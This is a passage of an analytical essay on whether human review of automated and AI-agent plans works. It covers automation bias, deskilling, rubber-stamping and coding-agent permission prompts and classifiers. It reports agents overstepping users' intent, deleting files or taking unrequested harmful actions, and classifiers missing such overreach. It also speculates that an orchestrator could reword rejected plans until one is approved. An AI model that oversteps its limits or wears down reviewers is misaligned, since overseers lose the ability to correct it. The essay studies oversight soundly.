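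This matters for reviewers because a student has no knowledge to rely on, while a manager with fifteen years in spare parts may understand a plan from a few lines.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, re-examined four studies in nuclear power-plant simulators. In one, from 2009, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the recordings and performance data for moments when crews had lost track, and found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the crew was in the loop. After experts analysed the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

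Two of the other studies, both from 2002, automated the written procedures that operators follow. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, awareness or handling of failures. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they didn't have to use the system. The second study used licensed crews and became the basis of *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). The crews' situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and failures didn't become harder to handle.

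Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the system that helped the crew kept working, so it would be unsurprising if better help made the stuck valve easier to deal with. They also objected that the study measured awareness by asking which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real effect. The crews' ratings of their own difficulties with staying in the loop supported the lumberjack effect.

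The objection about the valve matters most for approval gates. A strike at a supplier is like the stuck valve, since the orchestrator can help the manager respond to it. A wrong demand forecast is a failure in the automation itself, which the gate is supposed to catch. The power-plant study gives good reason to think that experienced people can work well alongside automation, but very little reason to think they would notice it giving bad advice. Other experiments measure how often people accept such advice.

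Other evidence from nuclear power supports the original concern. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures gave good performance and lowered workload but reduced operators' situation awareness. In a later rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson were still debating with their critics what should count as an automation failure.

### What the levels leave out

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels of automation help designers. Their fourth study, from 1998, compared high and low automation in realistic scenarios. When they later tried to verify the levels from records of what the automatic devices and operators had done, they could get almost any classification, depending on which reasonable formula they used.

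Some engineers have reached a similar view through practice. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US aviation regulator which found that several airlines had started with strict definitions of levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other aids on and off separately, so the combinations don't fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

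Wickens (2017) defends the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* and argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions can make it more useful in design. The scale is at least useful for describing permissions at an approval gate. But a manager who spends thirty minutes on each plan and one who spends three seconds are both at level 5, so the company can't tell from the level whether anyone is judging the plans.

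### Doctors and programmers

A manager who has lost track of today's stock can fix that by going to look. Losing the ability to tell a good plan from a bad one is worse, and recent studies of AI assistance suggest that this can happen to skilled people fairly quickly.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. The doctors still performed the examinations themselves after the AI arrived. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

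The study was observational and compared different patients, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop. It also concerns spotting things on a screen, a narrower skill than judging a purchasing plan. Still, the drop was large and appeared after only months of AI use.

Programmers are closer to the manager's situation because many now review plans and code that an AI agent has written. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is much of a reviewer's job. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code.

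This experiment measured how well people learned something new, not whether they forgot what they knew, so it is most relevant to the manager's successor, who may never have made a plan. Mitchell and colleagues are similarly concerned that people who use AI agents for work they haven't mastered may never develop the expertise to oversee it. They also cite research in which experienced developers, who had the skill to look further, decided more quickly by treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

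### A manager who never makes plans

The spare-parts manager avoids some of these problems. They don't have to watch a display for alarms or take control within seconds. The plan arrives once a day, and nothing new happens until they answer. Bainbridge thought that people working without time pressure could be "impressive problem solvers", and an approval gate can give the manager time to think if the company doesn't fill it with other work.

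The loss of knowledge is harder to avoid. If people learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, a reviewer learns rather poorly. The manager sees how approved plans turn out, but not what would have happened under a plan they refused or one that the orchestrator dropped. A manager who refuses 2% of 250 plans a year never finds out whether any of those five would have worked. They could easily become better at predicting the orchestrator's proposals without becoming any better at judging them.

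The manager will probably lose some kinds of judgement faster than others. Someone who has stopped placing orders will soon be unable to judge whether a supplier can deliver 300 seals by Thursday, because that depends on recent dealings with suppliers. But the manager can still talk to directors and customers, and learn from them that the company would rather lose a little money than depend on one supplier. This second kind of knowledge matters more to the claim about system-level agency, because it concerns what the company should aim for.

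But the manager can use it only if they notice that a plan raises the question. Tuesday's order for seals contains nothing about dependence on a supplier. A manager who used to place the orders would recognise the name and remember how hard it was to switch away last time. A successor who cared just as much about dependence but had only read plans would see 300 seals at a reasonable price, and could approve the order.

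## How often do reviewers accept wrong recommendations?

The manager's successor approved an order for seals because nothing in the plan looked wrong. Other reviewers approve a recommendation even when the evidence against it is on the same screen. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for accepting a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, or missing what the machine didn't flag. Studies of students, doctors and public officials have found widely different rates of it.

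Reviewers make two kinds of mistakes. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, as when the manager buys seals nobody needs because the plan includes them. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the gaskets run out because no plan mentioned them. An approval gate gives the manager a chance to catch only the first kind, because a shortage that the orchestrator overlooks isn't in the plan the manager reviews.

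In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguish automation bias from complacency. Complacency means checking a machine less than one should, usually because other tasks compete for attention, as when a manager doesn't open the delivery records. A manager with automation bias may open them, see the problem and still accept the orchestrator's recommendation. They argue that the two overlap, that both depend on where people direct their attention, and that experts are prone to both.

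### Wrong instructions in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both kinds of error in the 1990s with a simplified flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and it gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

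Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students followed the aid's six wrong instructions 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, so the totals alone would have hidden these errors.

The students followed some wrong instructions even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they thought 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to follow more of the wrong ones.

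The joystick needed constant attention and a gauge warning lasted ten seconds, so the students had much less time for each decision than a manager who reviews one plan a day. But they could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge, which is far easier than checking a demand forecast.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. They followed an average of 3.25 out of six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no difference, although the partner also had arithmetic problems to solve. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't help, and telling students they must verify had no reliable effect. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced errors of commission from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59, but nothing reduced errors of omission. A company that adds a second signature or a reminder to check carefully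 may therefore gain very little.

### Doctors with bad advice

In 2012, Kate Goddard and two colleagues reviewed 74 studies of automation bias. Where they could pool results, wrong advice from a decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would make 20 mistakes in 100 cases without advice would make about 25 with wrong advice.

Some later experiments found much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale used in breast-cancer screening. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

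| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. However, Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers didn't compare these results with unaided readings, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to what they think is AI advice, not how they work with a real product.

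AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which Yan Chen and colleagues had ten readers examine mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. When it wrongly marked a normal mammogram, readers cleared 39% of these cases, compared with 21% when reading alone. This may be because each mark came with a score, and a low score reassured readers about an area they already found suspicious. With only ten readers the figures are rough, but the harm came from the tool's omissions, which an approval gate doesn't address.

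Advice from a language model comes with fluent reasoning, which might make it harder to reject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for doctors who received the unaltered recommendations.

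This comparison includes the three cases in which both groups received good advice. The bad advice clearly did harm, but if the groups did equally well on those three cases, the doctors given planted errors still reached the right answer about 62% of the time on the other three.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before seeing a model's answer and the sources it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. Physicians did so in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The study didn't vary the citations at random, so the questions with convincing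 citations may have been harder. Still, the warehouse manager is in a similar position, because the orchestrator chooses the evidence that accompanies its plan.

Explanations may not stop reviewers from accepting wrong recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that showing doctors a model's reasoning didn't undo the influence of its biased answers, although that estimate is very imprecise.

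Evidence from ordinary practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses that software made from heart tracings. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, is more reassuring. Its researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had used the chatbot and did little better than chance, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, so the trial can't show how doctors respond to bad advice.

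### Alerts, claims and signatures

Reviewers sometimes find it easier to reject a recommendation than to accept it. Clinicians, for example, dismiss most of the reminders and drug warnings that interrupt them in medical record systems. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined more than a million reminders sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders and almost no drug warnings.

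Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But seeing more patients made no detectable difference, and clinicians didn't generally become less responsive to six new reminders over time. The study was observational, but it suggests that people, however busy they are, stop paying attention to requests that are rarely informative.

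Dismissing a reminder lets a clinician carry on working, as approving a request usually does for a manager at an approval gate, so the finding suggests that too many uninformative requests would lead managers to approve carelessly. Ancker and colleagues also point out that many dismissals are correct because clinicians know things about the patient that the software doesn't.

The repeated reminders also help show whether an orchestrator could get an unwanted plan approved by proposing it ten times. After dismissing a reminder, clinicians accepted only about 12% of its repeats for the same patient that year, compared with about 48% after accepting one. Their answers were therefore not independent, so the 65% chance of approval calculated earlier would be too high for reviewers who behaved like this. However, the reminders weren't designed to persuade anyone, and an orchestrator could change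 its wording.

An organisation can also design a review that nobody could do properly. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna were signing off on denials of claims that software had flagged. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials at a time. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine tests.

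Automation bias may hardly matter in this case, because a doctor who has 1.2 seconds can't open a patient's file, however sceptical the doctor is. This is rubber-stamping, meaning approval without an examination that could have led to rejection, even if every denial was correct. The doctors supplied almost no direction, if the test is whether a change in the reviewer's judgement would change the outcome.

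Governments often rely on the same kind of signature. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight can help agencies adopt flawed algorithms and shift the blame for the algorithms' mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that the makers of AI agents tell users to review and double-check but give them few ways to do so.

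Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania did this job fairly well, so Green's conclusion is too general if it implies that no reviewer can do it.

### Staff who overrode the score

Staff at the Allegheny County hotline for possible abuse or neglect decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. A technical fault sometimes gave the model wrong inputs, so staff saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

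Staff often did not accept wrong scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they called for an investigation of almost 60% of the reports that had been scored too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Later outcomes supported their choices. After investigation, the county offered services in more than half of the cases that had been scored too low, but in only 15% of the others in that range.

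Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The system labeled the highest-risk reports "mandatory," and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating them. They still investigated most of the reports that had this label by mistake (57%, compared with 66% of all reports with the label). Below the highest scores, there was no comparable difference in investigation rates between inflated and correct scores.

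A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model would have calculated with the right inputs. A correct score could still be a poor guide to a particular child, and many of the errors were small. The study was also retrospective, so it can't show why staff did well. But these were real decisions by trained people about real families, unlike those in the simulator and the written medical cases.

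The result also matters for human direction, because staff decisions matched the recalculated scores, which staff never saw, better than the scores on the screen. Something besides the displayed score influenced their decisions, most likely the calls and records they could check for themselves. For the warehouse to be tool-like, the manager's judgement would have to affect its plans in the same way.

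### Why the hotline was different

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Staff had the information from the call, access to the records behind the score, time to look at them, and the authority to overrule the score. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The researchers don't know whether people hired later would do as well, and the same concern applies to the warehouse manager's successor.

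The students in the simulator also had independent information, since their gauges were always accurate, but they had very little time to read them. The radiologists could study the whole mammogram, but the AI's suggestion was about that same image and a rating is partly a matter of judgement, so they had no other information that could contradict it. The hotline staff had information from a call that the model never received. The warehouse manager is in a similar position to the hotline staff after talking to a supplier that morning, but is closer to the radiologists if the plan is their only information.

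Authority matters because refusing can be harder for the reviewer than approving. Before the hotline had scores, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Some of that increase probably came from better information and some from the need to ask a supervisor. If the warehouse manager has to justify every refusal to a director but can approve with one click, the company should expect more approvals even if the plans don't improve.

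Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues shows that people rely less on a program after seeing it repeat a mistake. The radiologists, by contrast, started with ten correct suggestions.

But seeing mistakes can also make people too suspicious. In some studies, they ignored a program even though they had good reason to think it was more accurate than they were. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that aversion appears mostly in forecasting tasks, while automation bias appears mostly in diagnosis. Warehouse plans depend on forecasts, so the mammography results may overstate how often a manager would accept a bad plan and provide little evidence of how often the manager would refuse a good one.

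### What a 98% approval rate means

A company can't tell which kind of manager it has from the approval rate alone. If $b$ is the share of plans that are bad, $c$ is the share of bad plans the manager catches and $f$ is the share of good plans the manager wrongly refuses, the approval rate is

$$A=(1-b)(1-f)+b(1-c)$$

Suppose that 5 of the 250 plans in a year are bad, so $b$ is 0.02. A manager who makes no mistakes approves 98% of the plans, and one who approves everything approves 100%. Their approval rates differ by only two percentage points, and the difference disappears if the careless manager refuses five plans at random to look diligent.

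| Manager | Bad plans refused (of 5) | Good plans refused (of 245) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 4 | 1 | 98% |
| Refuses five plans at random | 0.1 on average | 4.9 on average | 98% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The company can learn more from the approval rate if the quality of the plans changes. If a fault in the forecasting service makes 50 of the 250 plans bad, a careful manager who still catches 80% of them and refuses one good plan approves about 84% of all plans. The manager who refuses five at random still approves 98%.

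*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. A pathologist who accepted every prediction would have been right almost 98% of the time. The researchers counted 12 readings in which adopting a wrong prediction made a pathologist's answer worse. The measure of review is their share of the 120 readings in which the AI was wrong, which is 10%, rather than their share of all readings, which is 0.2%.

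The same caution applies to the high approval rates of people who use coding agents. To judge a reviewer, someone has to know which proposals were bad and have enough of them to measure, which is why the experiments planted so many errors. A single year of warehouse plans contains too few bad ones. If there were five, a manager who catches only half of all bad plans would still have a 19% chance of catching at least four.

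Even a perfect count of bad plans would miss a gradual drift towards one supplier, because each order could be reasonable on its own.

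## What do people do when AI agents ask for permission?

Much of the direct evidence on how people review AI agents comes from programming, because coding agents so often stop to ask for permission. They usually ask to run one command or edit one file, and a developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day. Less often, the agent presents a plan for a whole task. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans.

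The 97%, like the warehouse manager's 98%, doesn't by itself show whether people are reviewing well. Anthropic also ran an experiment to test whether they notice a dangerous request.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

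The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that replaces the user in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they did worst where a second check was most needed. A company that stopped every command that either the classifier blocked or a tester refused would have stopped 943, compared with 937 using the classifier alone. Catching those six would have required a person to answer every prompt. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they give little reason to expect that people will catch what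 a classifier misses.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate, but fatigue explains only a small part of why testers approved 910 dangerous commands. If they had kept refusing at the early rate throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. The extra 36 are only 4% of the 910 they approved.

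Fatigue may explain only part of the drop from 17% to 5%. People who click quickly probably get through more prompts, so the late group may have included more testers who were careless from the start. The later commands probably weren't harder to recognise, because the classifier's success rate stayed flat.

So most of the failure was already there when the testers were fresh. Some may have picked up the habit of clicking "approve" in their own work. Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Hard-to-judge prompts can't fully explain Anthropic's result,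 though, if its planted commands were as clearly dangerous as the company describes.

The reviewer may also have a reason not to stop the agent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, who wants the task finished. The warehouse manager has a similar conflict if the company judges them on stock-outs.

### How far to trust the test

Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The company sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let the agent do more. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The developer Simon Willison agreed that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but said the classifier would still have missed 11%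 of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

The testers couldn't lose their own files, and might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a vendor's test environment could do real harm. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an engineer would protect a live customer database, but it is better evidence that showing someone a prompt doesn't make them examine it.

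From May to June 2026, Anthropic also collected sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may be more likely to keep manual approval. For example, Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each of the agent's actions by hand. So manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if manual reviewers were more careful.

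The classifier also did less well on a harder test in March 2026, when Anthropic tried it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, though its later experiment suggests that few people do.

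### What developers report

In independent surveys, many developers admit to approving actions without much scrutiny. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who build software with AI agents and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The share who believed they read carefully is more than three times the share of Anthropic's testers who refused the dangerous command. The two groups did different work, so the comparison doesn't prove that developers overrate themselves, but a company shouldn't accept a reviewer's word that they read everything.

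In the same survey, 76.6% of developers said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. This is sensible if dangerous requests look dangerous, but it helps less when an action that seems ordinary turns out to be part of a bad plan.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, including reading secret files, connecting to the internet and running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often did this for at least one type. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. A warehouse manager could likewise study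 every plan and still approve purchase orders without checking them closely.

People with more to lose weren't more careful in this survey. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm said they approved more without close review than the others did, for six of the seven types. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were also more likely to approve at least one type this way (70% compared with 43%). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

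These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast responses and other poor-quality answers. The survey also can't show how many bad actions people missed. But it does weaken the most obvious objection to Anthropic's experiment, which is that people would pay attention if the consequences were real.

Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan that comes closer to measuring mistakes. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and Yan compared approval of each action, automated review, and rules that people wrote in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. Participants had set most of the rules to "ask", so they were still prompted for decisions during the work, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

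### Why people argue with plans

The spare-parts gate applies to plans, so the 39% rejection rate for plans is more relevant to it than the 3% rate for prompts. The 39% rate shows that people who approve nearly every command don't necessarily approve everything an agent proposes.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes are the most informative things that agents show for approval, while the usual prompt contains only a single-line command. Reviewers also see a plan before most of the work is done, when changing course wastes little effort. Many users see a plan because they asked for one, so they are probably more willing to discuss it than someone whose work a prompt has interrupted. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

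But a rejected plan doesn't necessarily mean that someone caught a danger. In Claude Code, rejecting a plan only means asking for more planning, which a developer might do because the agent misunderstood the request, chose an unfamiliar library, or wrote a plan that was too long for the job. The same task can also produce several rejections. If every plan had a 39% chance of rejection and users continued until they approved one, there would be about 64 rejected plans for every 100 approved, even though users abandoned no tasks.

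In interviews with 17 experienced developers, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*) found that developers negotiated with their agents over plans. One asked an agent why it needed two classes (units of code) and why it had arranged the folders that way. Another wrote the most important piece of code by hand when the plan kept missing the point. The developers put effort into planning partly to avoid repairing the result later.

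After that, many of them stopped looking closely. Developers rarely watched an agent work, and several judged the result partly by whether the plan had looked good. One reviewed the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and didn't care what the agent did "in between". Others read every line of code at the end, especially when it had to fit into a larger system. Dhanorkar and colleagues mostly interviewed people at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked, and the tasks were fairly small. Someone supervising a longer job would have more reason to watch the agent, but would also have to follow much more work.

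The 39% is weak evidence about accidents. Anthropic planted dangerous commands but no dangerous plans, so it has no catch rate for plans to compare with the 13.6%. It also doesn't report how plans changed after users rejected them.

For the claim about system-level agency, however, a rejection over a matter of preference can matter as much as one that prevents an accident. If a developer objects to a library and the agent builds the program with another, the developer's judgement has changed what the composite does. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that people care more about what the agent builds and how it builds it than about danger. When asked why they stepped in, 65% of developers cited the agent misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction, and 54% cited a wrong or overcomplicated approach, but only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

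The spare-parts manager could do the same. A manager who sent back four plans in ten with comments would probably have more influence than one who refused one in fifty, even if none of the original plans was dangerous. But comments that only changed delivery dates or the wording of the summary wouldn't affect which supplier the company came to depend on.

### From prompts to an automated check

Many users had stopped answering every prompt before Anthropic changed the default. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic gives a figure of 5% for rules that allow any command, and another 43% for rules that allow programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses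 permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026, when users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

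A classifier is clearly an improvement for someone who had bypassed every check. But users who had already chosen a different default kept it unless they agreed to switch, so the change mainly affected people who were still getting prompts. They lost a check they may have been using badly and a regular opportunity to say no. They can switch back to manual approval at any time, but they have to think of it. By contrast, shell command prompts now include an option to approve the command and turn on auto mode in one step.

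The classifier has one advantage over the warehouse manager, who reads the orchestrator's arguments for its own plan. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before the classifier sees the record, leaving only the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, so the agent can't win approval with a persuasive argument.

What happens after a refusal matters more for the claim about replanning. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, although the agent may ask the user sooner. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has a similar system and reports that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. After most blocks, then, the agent replans and continues without a person approving the change,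 though this may be perfectly safe.

This kind of classifier also checks only for harmful actions and actions that go beyond the user's request, and isn't meant to choose a direction. If the manager asked the warehouse system to keep stock-outs under 2%, a similar check could block an order from an unknown website or an attempt to delete the accounts, but the fortieth sensible order from the same supplier shouldn't trigger it. People could still set the direction by reviewing plans while the classifier handled the tedious checks. But auto mode doesn't require users to review a plan first, and those who skip that step may contribute nothing between the original request and the finished work.

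### Letting the agent run

Experienced users require manual approval less often, but they interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by the number of sessions they have completed. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

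Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In oversight terms, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that people are steering the work as well as watching for accidents.

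The rise from 5% to 9% may reflect closer attention, but it could have other causes. Someone who no longer gets prompts can't refuse one, so interrupting is the main way left to object. Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs. If a new user's turn contained ten actions and an experienced user's contained thirty, interruptions would have fallen from one per 200 actions to about one per 333. The figures also don't show how many problems passed without an interruption. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents in real time, but 57% of respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey said they watched the output and intervened when needed.

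People also seem to supervise agents less as the work gets harder. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and couldn't see any review that customers carried out elsewhere, so the true figures may be higher. But if the difference is real, people are least involved in long, many-step work, where a system has the most room to develop a direction of its own.

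The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where it stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Such a question can be a better gate than a permission prompt because it shows the person an alternative. However, the study covers late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

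Someone also has to be present to interrupt an agent. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m., and in the morning the engineer found three proposed code changes. Agents on this team study errors in the driving software, propose a fix, run experiments, and use the results to decide what to try next, all to improve a score that people chose. This replanning loop is much like the warehouse's, but it runs many cycles in one night with no person between them. The engineers still decide whether to accept the code, and they can change the score before the next run.

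## How do delay and workload push reviewers out?

The agent at Nuro could run many cycles overnight only because none of them waited for the engineer. If each cycle had needed approval, the agent would have finished the first and stood idle until morning. A company can drop human review to avoid such delays without anyone deciding that human judgement is worthless. As machines get faster, each hour spent waiting for a person holds up more work, and the number of plans can grow much faster than the number of people able to read them.

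### Three times faster, then 21

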